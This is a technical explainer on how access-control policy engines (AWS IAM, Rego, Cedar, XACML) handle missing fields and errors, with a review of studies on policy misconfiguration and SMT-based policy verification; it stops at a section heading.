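AWS conditions are always true or false. By default, AWS treats a field missing from the request as a mismatch. In one example, users may remove their second login factor only if they used it within the past 3,600 seconds. If the request doesn't include the time since that login, the condition is false and the rule grants nothing.

Negated operators, by contrast, are true when the field is missing, so `StringNotEquals` remains the exact opposite of `StringEquals`. Other operators have their own rules. In the last column of this table, some other rule allows the request.

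| Operator | What it requires if the field is present | Value if the field is missing | Result in an allow rule | Result in a deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | the value is on the author's list | false | refuse | allow |
| `StringNotEquals` | the value is not on the list | true | allow | refuse |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | the value is on the list | true | allow | refuse |
| `ForAnyValue:StringEquals` | at least one value is on the list | false | refuse | allow |
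| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | every value is on the list | true | allow | refuse |

An author who wants to refuse requests with a missing field can use `StringEquals` in allow rules and `StringNotEquals` in deny rules. Istio similarly advises listing the paths that an allow rule permits and the paths that a deny rule exempts.

A sample policy in the AWS manual denies copying files into a bucket if the field for an encrypted connection is "false". According to AWS, a request without that field does not match, so the deny rule does not apply. The rule works as long as every request contains the field. To also block requests without it, the author could deny any request unless the field is "true".

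Refusing when a field is missing can also block legitimate users. The requester's network address is missing when the request arrives through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's network and an AWS service. A rule that allows requests from the office's addresses therefore does not apply to a colleague who uses that connection. Given the documented behavior of negated operators, a rule that denies requests from every address outside the office would block the same colleague, even if another rule allowed the request.

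In the discussion of FrostFS's *WIP*, an unfinished change to the storage system's policy engine, one developer thought that a "not equals" condition should be false if the field was missing. Another wanted to keep the existing behavior, which treated a missing field as empty text, so that it differed from any required value. That developer pointed out that AWS's conditions gave the same result. The field specified how to encrypt an uploaded file. If the condition were false when the field was missing, a rule denying uploads not encrypted with a given method would let through uploads that specified no encryption.

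### A queue open to everyone

Backes and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of operator. They compare two policies for a message queue, where programs leave messages for other programs to collect. The policy author wants the queue to accept messages only from `mytopic`, a channel in AWS's notification service. Both policies allow any principal to send messages if the request meets a condition on `aws:sourceArn`, the field that identifies the AWS resource that caused the request. The policies differ only in the condition's operator, which is `ArnEquals` in one and `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` in the other.

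Write *s* for the source, ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "if … then". The two conditions are:

- `ArnEquals`: (*s* exists) ∧ (*s* = `mytopic`)
- `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`: (*s* exists) ⇒ (*s* = `mytopic`)

An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The second condition therefore means "*s* does not exist, or *s* is `mytopic`".

| Message | `ArnEquals` | `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` |
|---|---|---|
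| from `mytopic` | allow | allow |
| from another topic | refuse | refuse |
| with no source | refuse | allow |

The source field is present only when a resource triggers one AWS service to call another on the resource owner's behalf, so any message a user sends directly has no source. Because the policy accepts any principal, the second version opens the queue to everyone. An author who tested it with the right topic and a wrong one would see the expected result both times.

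Zelkova, the researchers' tool for translating policies into logical formulas, correctly classifies the first policy as closed to the world and the second as open.

The operator makes more sense for fields that can hold several values, such as the labels on a resource. Let *V* be the set of values in the request and *P* the author's list. `ForAllValues` requires every member of *V* to be in *P*, and `ForAnyValue` requires at least one to be. If *V* is empty, `ForAnyValue` is false, but `ForAllValues` is true because *V* has no member outside *P*. Logicians call the latter vacuous truth. In everyday speech, "all the labels are approved" suggests that there are some labels, but `ForAllValues` does not require any.

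AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* warns that `ForAllValues` can make an allow rule too permissive and says not to use it on fields that hold at most one value, such as the source. It also recommends always adding a `Null` condition, which can require the field to exist. With that requirement, the queue's condition becomes (*s* exists) ∧ ((*s* exists) ⇒ (*s* = `mytopic`)), which is equivalent to the `ArnEquals` formula.

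The same problem arises with fields that do hold several values. In *Controlling access to KMS keys using aliases fails*, a thread on AWS's help forum, the accepted answer contains a rule that lets someone enable and disable an encryption key if all its aliases include "Test". The answer adds a `ForAnyValue` condition, because otherwise the rule would also cover every key with no alias.

In a deny rule, the two operators have the opposite effect when the field is missing. `ForAnyValue` is false, so the rule does not apply. `ForAllValues` is true, so the rule blocks requests its author may not have had in mind. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* repeats the warning for a rule that denies changes to labels with certain prefixes.

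A careful reader could still be confused by the manual's tables of sample results. When the field is missing, one table gives "Match" for `ForAllValues:ArnLike`, but another gives "No match" for `ForAllValues:StringNotLike`. The second table also gives "Match" for a value on the list, although the operator is negated, so "match" there probably means that the value is on the list, not that the condition is true. The rule in that example denies access to storage outside certain parts of an organization, so an author who took the table literally would expect it not to apply to the requests it blocks.

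### Asking for a check only if the field exists

AWS also lets authors choose the if-then reading explicitly by adding `IfExists` to an operator's name. Backes and colleagues give the formula for `StringEqualsIfExists` as (field exists) ⇒ (field = value), the same form as in the open queue.

The suffix solves a problem that the AWS manual illustrates with a policy labeled `THISPOLICYDOESNOTWORK`. The policy is meant to let a user start virtual machines of three types. Starting a machine also requires access to a disk image, a key pair and other resources, and AWS evaluates the rule for each of them. Those resources have no machine type, so the condition is false for them and the user cannot start any machine. With `StringLikeIfExists`, the rule still restricts the machine's type but skips that check for resources that have no type.

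`IfExists` treats a condition as met whenever the field is missing, even if the author expected it to be present. An author could instead write separate rules for machines and for the other resources, and keep the strict operator for machines. That makes the policy longer, but it relies on fewer assumptions.

Adding `IfExists` to a negated operator changes nothing, because `StringNotEquals` and `StringNotEqualsIfExists` are both true when the field is missing. A deny rule with either operator therefore blocks requests that lack the field, even if its author added `IfExists` to exempt them.

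### Undefined values in Rego

Open Policy Agent uses a language called Rego, in which a result can be undefined as well as true or false. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* gives the example of a set containing the names "dev", "prod" and "smoke1". A query for "smoke2" returns "undefined decision", not false.

A missing field is undefined, and a rule does not fire if any expression it depends on is undefined. By default, the same happens when a built-in function fails, for example because it received the wrong type of data. A deny rule can therefore fail to fire without an error message, and a deny rule with a misspelled field name never fires.

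The usual protection is a default value. The *Rego Cheat Sheet* from Styra, the company that created the language, starts with `default allow := false` and then allows access if the user is an internal administrator. If the request does not indicate whether the user is internal, the allow rule does not apply and `allow` is false.

But a default can allow too much when a field is missing. In another example on the cheat sheet, the request quota is 100 by default, 1,000 for internal users and 50 for users on a trial plan. If a trial user's request doesn't include the plan, the rule that restricts the quota to 50 doesn't apply, and the user gets 100.

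A schema can catch some of these errors earlier. Kosli, whose product evaluates customers' Rego policies, compiles each policy against a schema of its input and rejects a policy that reads a field the input cannot have. The schema omits some of the more deeply nested data, so it does not catch misspelled names there. Kosli also tells policy authors to start with a fail-safe default.

### Skipped rules in Cedar

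In Cedar, reading a missing attribute causes an error. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error and decides from the remaining ones. An error therefore stops a permit rule from granting access and a forbid rule from blocking it.

Cedar and Rego differ on negation. Rego has two ways to write that a status is not "suspended", and they give different results when the status is missing. A comparison with `!=` is undefined, so the rule does not fire. An equality test with `not` in front of it is true, because `not` succeeds when the test is undefined. In Cedar, negating an error still gives an error.

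The next table gives the result for the workshop's members who have no status. In the two rows with deny rules, another rule allows all members.

| Rule | AWS | Rego with `!=` | Rego with `not` | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if status is "active" | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Allow if status is not "suspended" | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Deny if status is "suspended" | allow | allow | allow | allow |
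| Deny if status is not "active" | refuse | allow | refuse | allow |

The rows without a negation are the same in both Rego columns because the author has no choice to make. Translating the last rule word for word from AWS to Cedar would turn a refusal into an allow. The rule "deny if status is suspended" is probably the most natural way to express the workshop's concern, but none of the engines refuses a member with no status under it.

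Authors can avoid the error by testing for the attribute first, as in `principal has optionalValue && principal.optionalValue < 100`. This works because Cedar does not evaluate the right side of `&&` if the left side is false. Cedar's validator reports uses of optional attributes that lack such a test.

This shortcut can also hide errors. The blog One Cloud Please explains that Cedar reports an error only if it evaluates the faulty expression. A rule might work on every request its author tries, then fail on the first one that makes Cedar evaluate the rule's second half. The blog suggests that developers might refuse any request for which Cedar returns both an allow and an error. That protects against a forbid rule being skipped because of an error, but one faulty rule could then block people whom a working permit rule would allow.

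### An explicit "cannot tell" in XACML

OASIS's XACML standard defines the results Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. Indeterminate means the engine could not complete the evaluation. When a rule refers to an attribute, the author specifies whether the attribute must be present. If a required attribute is missing, the result is Indeterminate. If an optional attribute is missing, the engine continues with an empty set of values, and the outcome depends on the function that receives the set.

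Version 3.0 of the standard also records what an Indeterminate result could have been. A deny rule that fails with an error could have produced a Deny, and an allow rule a Permit. Under the deny-overrides scheme, a matching allow rule and a failed deny rule together give "Indeterminate, either Permit or Deny". Cedar would return an allow here and list the error beside it.

The program that called the engine still has to grant or refuse access. The standard describes a deny-biased caller, which grants access only on a Permit, and a permit-biased caller, which refuses only on a Deny. So the same policy can fail closed in one application and open in another.

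Callers of other engines also face this decision when the engine gives no answer at all. Kubernetes can ask Open Policy Agent to check a change before accepting it, and a setting called `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the check fails to respond. Trail of Bits' *OPA* (2020) lists ten issues from a two-week review of the project. The only one rated high in severity was an insecure value for this setting in the default installation. With that value, even correctly written rules gave no protection while the engine was down.

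### Testing engines on errors and undefined values

Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes one of the few attempts to test several engines on these cases. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, paid the security company Doyensec to build a test framework, and its own engine is one of the four tested. Another is OpenFGA, which decides access from relationships, such as who owns a document.

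The framework builds on a study that AWS, the developer of Cedar, commissioned from the security company Trail of Bits. Ian Smith and Kelly Kaoudis wrote the white paper, *Cedar, Rego, and OpenFGA Policy Languages*, which Trail of Bits' *full content index* dates to August 2024. According to *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, a forum post about the study, they described a generic system that uses a policy language, listed threats to it, and judged how well each language mitigated them. The study was an analysis on paper, and Doyensec wanted tests that people could run.

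Each of Doyensec's 27 tests has a description, separate inputs for each engine and an expected result. The framework runs each engine in its own container, an isolated software environment, and compares its result with the expected one. The first five tests cover errors and undefined values.

| Test | Rego | Cedar | OpenFGA | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny rules hold even if a runtime error occurs | fail | fail (predicted) | pass | pass |
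| 2. Arithmetic overflow and missing entities cause validation errors | pass | fail | not applicable | pass |
| 3. Undefined values in rules do not affect decisions | fail | pass | pass | not applicable |
| 4. Negating an undefined value does not lose an expected denial | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5. The policy gives an explicit allow or deny | fail | pass (predicted) | pass (predicted) | pass (predicted) |

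The wording of test 4 is adapted because the original title is ambiguous. Four of the eighteen results here, including three of the four on test 5, are marked "predicted", meaning the testers expected them but did not measure them.

Some of the results agree with the documentation. In both Rego and Cedar, an error can stop a deny rule from applying, as in test 1, and the behavior of `not` explains Rego's failure on test 4. Cedar's pass on test 3 is less expected, since Cedar skips a forbid rule that reads a missing attribute. The outcome presumably depends on the policy Doyensec wrote.

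That is a limitation of the whole exercise. A Rego policy with a default gives an explicit answer, so the failure on test 5 shows that the language lets authors omit the default, not that every Rego policy has the fault. Test 2 is about validation errors, but Cedar's validator needs a schema, and the inputs that Teleport lists for Cedar tests do not include one.

Teleport says the framework is for tracking each engine from one version to the next, and discourages using it to compare engines. The testers did not optimize the engines or their containers. The same article nevertheless calls Rego "error-prone" and says that Teleport's engine "performs reliably". Because Teleport paid for the work, the individual failures, which anyone can check by rerunning the tests, are more useful than that verdict.

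### What more information should be able to change

In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (2006), Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proposed several properties for comparing policy languages. One of them, which they call safety, concerns incomplete requests. A language is safe if, whenever a policy allows a request, the policy also allows any request that contains the same information and possibly more.

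In a safe language, adding information to a request can turn a deny into an allow, but never an allow into a deny. For example, under the rule "allow if status is active", the engine denies a workshop member whose status is missing and, as people would expect, allows them once somebody enters "active".

The rule "Deny if status is suspended" violates the property in every engine compared above. A suspended member with no recorded status can book a machine, but loses access once the status is recorded. Such a rule is reliable only if the system that supplies the fields never fails and the requester cannot influence which fields reach the engine.

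To satisfy safety, however, the engine would have to refuse all the workshop's longstanding members until somebody filled in their records. The AWS policy that blocked every machine from starting was also too restrictive, and its author had to loosen it.

*On Missing Attributes in Access Control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) treats a missing attribute as having a value that the engine failed to retrieve. The engine should then consider each value the attribute could have and report every decision that could result. The paper shows that XACML's method can give a different answer, because it evaluates the parts of a policy separately and combines the results.

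Suppose one workshop rule allows active members to book and another allows members who are not active to book. One of the rules applies whatever a member's status is, so the decision should be Permit. But if the rules require the status to be present and it is missing, each rule evaluates to Indeterminate, and so does XACML's combined result. A deny-biased caller would then refuse a member whom the policy allows to book whether or not they are active.

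Considering every possible value avoids this error but can take much more work. If three fields are missing and each has ten possible values, there are 1,000 completed requests to evaluate.

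## How often rules differ from what their authors meant

To count a policy's errors, researchers have to compare *E*, the requests the engine allows, with *I*, the requests the author meant to allow. *I* is rarely recorded, so they need a substitute for it, and each substitute exposes only some of the errors.

| Substitute for *I* | Errors it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers to questions | both kinds | requests that nobody thinks of |
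| A task with a known right answer | both kinds | how often such tasks come up in real work |
| Corrections that people make later | mostly unintended denies | errors that nobody notices |
| The access that similar users have | both kinds | errors that a whole group shares |
| Published security guidelines | overly broad rules | whether the author wanted the rule to be broad |

### Asking people what they want

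In *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin compared the Facebook settings of 65 Columbia University students with what the students said they wanted. In late 2010, each student filled in a grid of twelve subjects (such as alcohol, religion and family) and four audiences (ranging from friends to everyone), marking each of the 48 combinations "show", "hide" or no preference.

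A program then used keywords to sort the posts on the student's profile by subject, and four test accounts to check which posts each audience could see. If a post's visibility contradicted the grid, the program showed the student the post and asked whether this was a mistake. Without that step, the researchers would have counted many false alarms as mistakes, because someone who wants to hide everything about alcohol may not mind others seeing a post about a wine-colored coat.

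All 65 students confirmed at least one mistake, although 95% of the sample had said that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. Of the 1,191 confirmed mistakes, 778 were unintended allows and 413 were unintended denies. Wrongful rejections, however, were the larger group among the regular expression bugs that Wang and colleagues collected. The systems are very different, but the results may differ partly because the Facebook program checked for both kinds of error, whether or not anyone had noticed them.

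The result for all 65 students is weak evidence of how often a single setting is wrong, because one mistake is easy to find when 48 preferences are compared with every post on a profile. But the program would have missed any post that discussed a subject without using one of the expected words.

It is also unclear how much the students cared about the mistakes. They planned to do nothing about 76% of them, and were willing to act on 30% of the unintended allows and 15% of the unintended denies. Some of the preferences in the grid may have been weak, although Madejski and colleagues conclude that Facebook's privacy controls were flawed beyond repair. Some students may also not have known how to fix the mistakes. *Oops, I Did it Again* describes an experiment in which participants had to set up policies that a social network's controls could not express. Alerts about possible errors did not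 help on their own, but participants made significantly fewer errors when the alerts came with a choice of solutions.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Madejski and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Liu and others asked Facebook users for the ideal audience of ten of their photos, and 63% of the photos had a different setting. They also cite a 2006 survey of 209 users by Acquisti and Gross, in which 77% knew how visible their profiles were. That survey tested whether people knew *E*, but people can know exactly what they are sharing and still wish they were sharing less.

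Even careful answers about access leave gaps. Fisler and Krishnamurthi interviewed twelve professors in one computer science department about who should have access to what in its software for job applications. All twelve had known the hiring process for years. Nine stated some rules by analogy, in the form "treat X the same as Y". One professor wanted a role to have more access than a second role and less than a third, but did not know which restrictions would achieve that.

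Only four of the twelve people interviewed mentioned that a person's roles can overlap or change. For example, a graduate student may apply for a job in the department, and an applicant who gets the job may later be able to read their own reference letters. If a researcher reconstructed *I* from the other eight interviews, it would have no entry for those letters, so the comparison would not record an error if the engine showed them to the new professor.

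### Giving people a task with a known answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling participants what the policy should achieve. Reeder and colleagues did this in their experiment with conflicting rules in a simulated Windows file system. They counted a task as correct only if the final permissions met the stated goal and the participant had made no unnecessary changes.

Two groups used a grid of permissions, and a third group of 18 students used the ordinary Windows permission screens and the Windows scheme for resolving conflicts. The third group completed 33.3% of the tasks correctly and left the wrong permissions in the rest. The table gives the success rates for four of the six tasks.

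| Task | Grid, specific rules win | Grid, Windows scheme | Ordinary Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Charles to a group that may not read certain files, but let him keep reading them | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Remove Lance from a group and keep him out of a folder | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Resolve a conflict like Lance's, but give the person access | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Give Pablo access to files that one of his groups may not use | 72% | 22% | 39% |

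Lance's case shows how removing someone from a group can widen their access. Participants had to remove Lance from this year's group of head teaching assistants, which had a rule denying access to the gradebook. He also belonged to last year's group, which had a rule allowing it. After his removal, the only remaining deny rule covered the whole folder. Under the Windows scheme, last year's allow rule took precedence because it named the file itself. The grid displayed the resulting permissions, so participants who used it had a better chance of noticing the change.

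These failure rates are not an estimate of how often Windows administrators get rules wrong. The researchers chose the six tasks because each involved a conflict between rules. The participants used computers every day but had never been system administrators, and their ten minutes of training did not explain exactly how rules combine. The experiment is better evidence of the scheme's effect, because two of the groups differed only in the scheme. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) reports that the scheme made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks.

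A laboratory task also makes permissions the participant's main concern, while in ordinary work they are usually a side issue. *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, by Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues, describes four studies of an interface meant to keep people aware of their policy while they were busy with something else. Problems with the method affected the results of each study.

### Watching what people correct

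When an engine wrongly refuses a request, people often correct the policy, and a record of those corrections is evidence of what they wanted in real use. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter had such a record for *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (2011). It came from Grey, an experimental system that controlled 25 doors in a building at one of their institutions. The 29 users opened doors with their smartphones. Anyone the system refused could ask a person with authority over the door, who could grant access from their own phone.

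The log covers 10,911 attempts to open a door and 212 corrections people had to make at the time of access. In 39 cases the user waited more than ten minutes, and in 21 of those more than an hour.

The error rate depends on whether one counts attempts or pairs of a user and a door. The 212 corrections amount to 1.9% of all attempts, but people open the same doors day after day. The 29 users and 25 doors form only 725 possible pairs, so if every correction concerned a different pair, at least 29% of the pairs in use needed one. The 1.9% figure is a better measure of how often people got stuck, and the 29% figure is a better measure of how incomplete the policy was.

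Many of these corrections probably reflected new decisions rather than mistakes in the rules. Grey let people add permissions when the need arose, and the researchers point out that an intended policy often develops in response to new situations. A professor who has never considered whether a new student may use the laboratory has not made a mistake by leaving that student out of the rules.

The log doesn't help identify unintended allows, and a corrected policy isn't always what its author would want. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators respond to refusals. Shen and colleagues cite the paper on fixes that introduce a security misconfiguration. A researcher who treated the corrected policy as the intended one would count the excess permissions from such a fix as correct.

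### Predicting missing permissions from access logs

Bauer, Garriss and Reiter used association rule mining to look for the missing permissions before anyone needed them. This statistical method finds things that tend to occur together, such as doors that the same people open.

Suppose ten volunteers at a theater use a similar system. Five have opened the costume store, and four of those five have also opened the sewing room. The method produces the rule "costume store ⇒ sewing room" and rates it with two numbers. Let *S*(*x*) be the share of all users who have opened every door in the set *x*.

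- **Support** is *S*(*x* ∪ *y*), the share of users who have opened all the doors in the rule. Here it is 4/10, or 40%.
- **Confidence** is *S*(*x* ∪ *y*) / *S*(*x*), the share of users fitting the first half of the rule who also fit the second. Here it is 4/5, or 80%.

The program predicts that the fifth volunteer should also have access to the sewing room and sends that prediction to someone who can grant the access. A rule with 100% confidence has no exceptions, so it leads to no predictions.

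Some patterns are a poor guide to who should have permission. In the researchers' example, an outer door is close to a professor's office, so mostly the professor and the professor's students use it. The rule "outer door ⇒ office" would make the program ask the professor to admit everyone who uses that door. The program therefore lowers a rule's score after each wrong prediction and eventually stops using the rule.

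To judge the predictions, the researchers asked each person in charge of a resource which users on a list they would be willing to let in. They then replayed the log. With a minimum confidence of 40% and a minimum support of one user, the predictions covered 58% of the intended policy. Asking up to two people about each prediction would have reduced delayed accesses by 43% without increasing the total time users spent on the system.

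The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if the access was intended and the user had not yet used it, even if the rules already allowed it. Seven outer doors were open to everyone from the start, so the program could get credit for predicting that someone should be able to open one of them. The 58% therefore measures how much of *I* the program found, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of errors found, and the errors lay only in *I* minus *E*.

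Bauer, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations*, corrected this. They used a variant of the door data with 38 users, 35 resources and 26,383 accesses over 1,113 days. Each access came with a record of the permission behind it, such as membership in a group, from which the researchers could work out what else the user was already allowed to do. They called a prediction helpful only if the access was intended and was not already known to be in force. With *H* for the helpful predictions and *W* for the wrong ones, their two measures are:

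- benefit = |*H*| / |*I*|
- accuracy = |*H*| / (|*H*| + |*W*|)

| Method at one setting of the program | Benefit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old count, which includes access already in force | 39.5% | 79.1% |
| New count | 25.8% | 46.1% |
| New count, and the program also knows users' groups and roles | 27.6% | 48.7% |
| New count, and the program also knows all access that follows from earlier records | 37.3% | 59.5% |

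With the new count, administrators would have rejected more than half of the predictions that reached them. The highest benefit at any setting fell from 86.8% to 59.6%. Benefit can't reach 100%, because people have to use some of their access before there is a pattern to learn from.

The last row of the table is encouraging because the program recovered most of the lost benefit once it had the information used to correct the count. But all four rows come from one office. The researchers note that much of the access there was to resources open to everyone. They expected this could make their method look better than it is, so they added computer-generated policies.

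Both papers deal only with wrongful refusals. A similar program could flag people who have access that their peers lack, but it would need a list of permissions, because an access log omits unused permissions.

### Comparing people with their peers

*Understanding policy intent and misconfigurations from implementations*, by Naldurg, Bhagwan and Das, starts from such a list. Their tool, Baaz, finds each set of users who can access the same files. It then compares these sets with groups from another source, such as mailing lists or the organization chart, on the assumption that members of a group should have the same access.

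For example, a newspaper's photo desk might have a mailing list of nine people. Eight of them can open the folder of photographers' contracts, and so can a former intern. Baaz would report the ninth member as possibly lacking access and the intern as possibly having too much. An administrator then decides whether each case is an error, a deliberate exception or a sign that the mailing list is out of date. Baaz can also compare the sets of users with one another, without an outside list.

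Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg (2010) ran Baaz on an organization's file server that held confidential data and found ten high-level security issues. The method can therefore find unintended permissions in a working system, but the count of ten doesn't give an error rate, because Baaz reports only cases in which someone's access differs from that of their peers.

Naldurg and colleagues prove that if administrators keep fixing the reported errors and recording the exceptions, and the outside groups do not change, the list of suspected errors eventually settles. In practice, this took two or three rounds. But the policy may still not match anyone's intentions, and the researchers say they may not be able to guarantee completeness. For example, if the whole photo desk had received access to the contracts by mistake, nobody would stand out. The tool also ranks small inconsistencies first, so an error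 that affects half a group may end up far down the list.

van Ede, Khasuntsev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Anomalous Misconfigurations in AWS Identity and Access Management Policies*, applied a similar idea to cloud policies from three enterprises. They compared it with tools that look for a fixed list of known faults. Their method had slightly lower precision, meaning that a somewhat larger share of its warnings were false, but it correctly detected 3.7 to 6.4 times as many misconfigurations. On these policies, the fixed lists therefore found at most about 27% as many errors as the anomaly detector. Anyone who uses such a tool to measure how common errors are could get a figure that is several times too low.

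### Broad permissions and unintended ones

Researchers who survey working systems often have no access to the rules' authors and instead compare the rules with published guidelines. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) did this for firewalls, which are policy engines for network traffic. It examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. Wool looked for twelve kinds of error and found nine of them in more than half of the rule sets. Only one firewall had just one error.

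Wool led the development of a commercial program for analyzing firewall rules and cofounded a network security company, so he had an interest in the result. The rule sets came from organizations willing to pay for an audit, and Wool acknowledges that this may have biased the sample toward badly configured firewalls.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 Check Point and Cisco firewall rule sets from 2003 to 2005. This time the list had 36 errors, and the sample came from companies that used the same commercial program.

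| What the firewall allowed | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| Outgoing email from more than 256 addresses | over 80% |
| Outgoing peer-to-peer traffic, such as file sharing | over 60% |
| Any service to any destination | over 60% |
| Incoming email to more than 256 addresses | over 45% |
| Incoming file transfers to more than 256 addresses | over 45% |
| Incoming traffic for Windows file and printer sharing | 42% |

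All of these permissions are broad, but the survey cannot establish which were unintended. An office may want every computer to be able to send email, and a rule that allows this may be risky but does what its author meant. In the earlier paper, Wool explains that a policy one company accepts may be unacceptable to another. The data also did not show which computers were servers and which were desktop machines.

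Wool used the threshold of 256 addresses to better infer what a rule's author intended. A company has to let visitors reach its web servers, but it rarely has hundreds of servers on one network. If a rule lets web traffic reach more than 256 addresses, its author probably meant it to reach far fewer.

The two most frequent errors in the 2004 survey also look like misunderstandings. One was the destination "Any" in rules for outgoing traffic. Authors typically use it to give staff internet access, but it also covers the company's other networks, including the one for its public servers. The other was a named set of addresses that included computers on both sides of the firewall, although authors usually assume such a set is entirely on one side. In both cases, the author probably pictured fewer computers than the engine included. Wool concedes that these two items are open to dispute, because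 other rules can block the unwanted traffic.

Some of the broad permissions may have been defaults that nobody chose. Older versions of FireWall-1 let certain kinds of traffic pass from anywhere to anywhere by default. Version 4.1 turned those settings off and added a setup assistant, which together could have prevented five of the twelve errors. The average number of errors was 9.63 in the older versions and 7.17 in the newer ones. Wool suggests that the drop was smaller than five because companies that upgraded existing rule sets kept their old settings. In the 2010 survey, which left out errors specific to one manufacturer, newer versions were no better than older ones.

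Both surveys found more errors in more complex rule sets. For Check Point firewalls, the 2010 paper defines complexity *C* as the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of named sets of addresses. The expected number of errors is roughly 8 log₁₀ *C* − 10, or about 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard to manage and recommends adding a separate firewall for a new part of the network. But the survey counted each type of error once per firewall, and a set with more rules has more chances to contain each type. The correlation would therefore appear even if administrators were equally careful with every rule. By the same formula, ten firewalls with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 140 errors in total. Splitting up a large rule set might limit the damage from each error without reducing the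 number of faulty rules.

Researchers can sometimes identify unintended permissions without asking anyone, if hardly any author could want them. Skverer, for example, counted unregistered GitHub names that cloud roles still trusted. An author may have good reasons to trust every repository in an organization, but probably didn't mean to trust whoever next registers the organization's abandoned name.

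## Checking a cloud policy against a stated property with a logic solver

If someone can state exactly what a policy must never allow, a program can check the policy against that statement for every possible request. This doesn't require a list of known faults to search for.

AWS does this with Zelkova, the tool that correctly told the two nearly identical queue policies apart. Zelkova turns policies into formulas and passes them to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. Stedi, which processes business documents such as purchase orders and has built a similar checker, explains the idea with a puzzle. There are twenty apples and oranges in total, with four more oranges than apples. A solver would find twelve oranges and eight apples. With five more oranges than apples instead, no whole numbers would fit, and the solver would report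 that the formula is unsatisfiable.

To prove that a policy never allows something, Zelkova uses the solver to search for a request that the policy allows and the property forbids. If no such request exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which is usually the result people want for security because it means the property holds for all requests.

### From rules to a formula

Backes and colleagues represent a request with the variables *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource, and one more for each other field. They build the formula in three steps, using ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

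1. A condition becomes (field exists) ∧ (op(field, *v*₁) ∨ op(field, *v*₂) ∨ …). Here op is a comparison, such as equality, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the values the author listed.
2. A rule becomes (*p* is on the rule's list) ∧ (*a* is on its list) ∧ (*r* is on its list) ∧ (all its conditions hold).
3. The policy becomes (Allow₁ ∨ Allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(Deny₁ ∨ Deny₂ ∨ …).

The last line is *A* minus *D* in logical notation, and it is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The formula in step 1 is for ordinary operators, and negated ones need a different formula.

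### The course files in full

The university course with the exam and the answer sheet shows how this works. Policy X is what the author wants:

- Allow students to read `cs240/Exam.pdf`.
- Allow teaching assistants to read `cs240/Exam.pdf` and `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

Policy Y is the shorter version with a wildcard:

- Allow everyone to read `cs240/*`.
- Deny students the reading of `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

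AWS's name for reading a file is `getObject`, and the example calls the two groups `students` and `tas`. The encoding is:

- X₀: *a* = `getObject` ∧ *p* = `students` ∧ *r* = `cs240/Exam.pdf`
- X₁: *a* = `getObject` ∧ *p* = `tas` ∧ (*r* = `cs240/Exam.pdf` ∨ *r* = `cs240/Answer.pdf`)
- X: X₀ ∨ X₁
- Y₀: *a* = `getObject` ∧ *r* matches `cs240/*`
- Y₁: *a* = `getObject` ∧ *p* = `students` ∧ *r* = `cs240/Answer.pdf`
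- Y: Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁

Y₀ does not mention *p*, because the rule applies to everyone.

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, the solver tests whether X ⇒ Y is true for every request. It looks for an exception, a request that makes X true and Y false. Y is false only if Y₀ is false or Y₁ is true.

- If X is true, Y₀ can't be false, because both of X's rules cover only the reading of files whose names begin with `cs240/`.
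- Y₁ can't be true either. It requires a student reading the answers, but X₀ covers only the exam and X₁ covers only teaching assistants.

There is no exception, so Y is at least as permissive as X. The reverse, Y ⇒ X, has many exceptions:

| Who reads which file | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student, exam | allow | allow |
| Student, answers | refuse | refuse |
| Teaching assistant, exam | allow | allow |
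| Teaching assistant, answers | allow | allow |
| Student, class roster | refuse | allow |
| Stranger, exam | refuse | allow |
| Stranger, answers | refuse | allow |

An author who tried only the first four requests would think the policies were the same. Y denies students access to the answers but grants it to strangers, because its deny rule names only students.

The proof that X ⇒ Y also depends on how the example represents people. The variable *p* holds one string, so nobody can be both a student and a teaching assistant. If somebody could be both, X would let that person read the answers and Y would not, and the proof would fail.

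Zelkova runs the comparison in both directions to get one of four results:

| Does the second policy allow everything the first allows? | Does the first allow everything the second allows? | The first policy is |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent |
| yes | no | less permissive |
| no | yes | more permissive |
| no | no | incomparable |

In 2018, Zelkova did not show users an example request to explain a result. When a solver finds an exception, it has a value for every variable, and Backes and colleagues planned to turn these values into a concrete counterexample. Without one, the person who wrote Y would learn that the policy was too permissive but not that it exposed the class roster.

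### Writing the property as a policy

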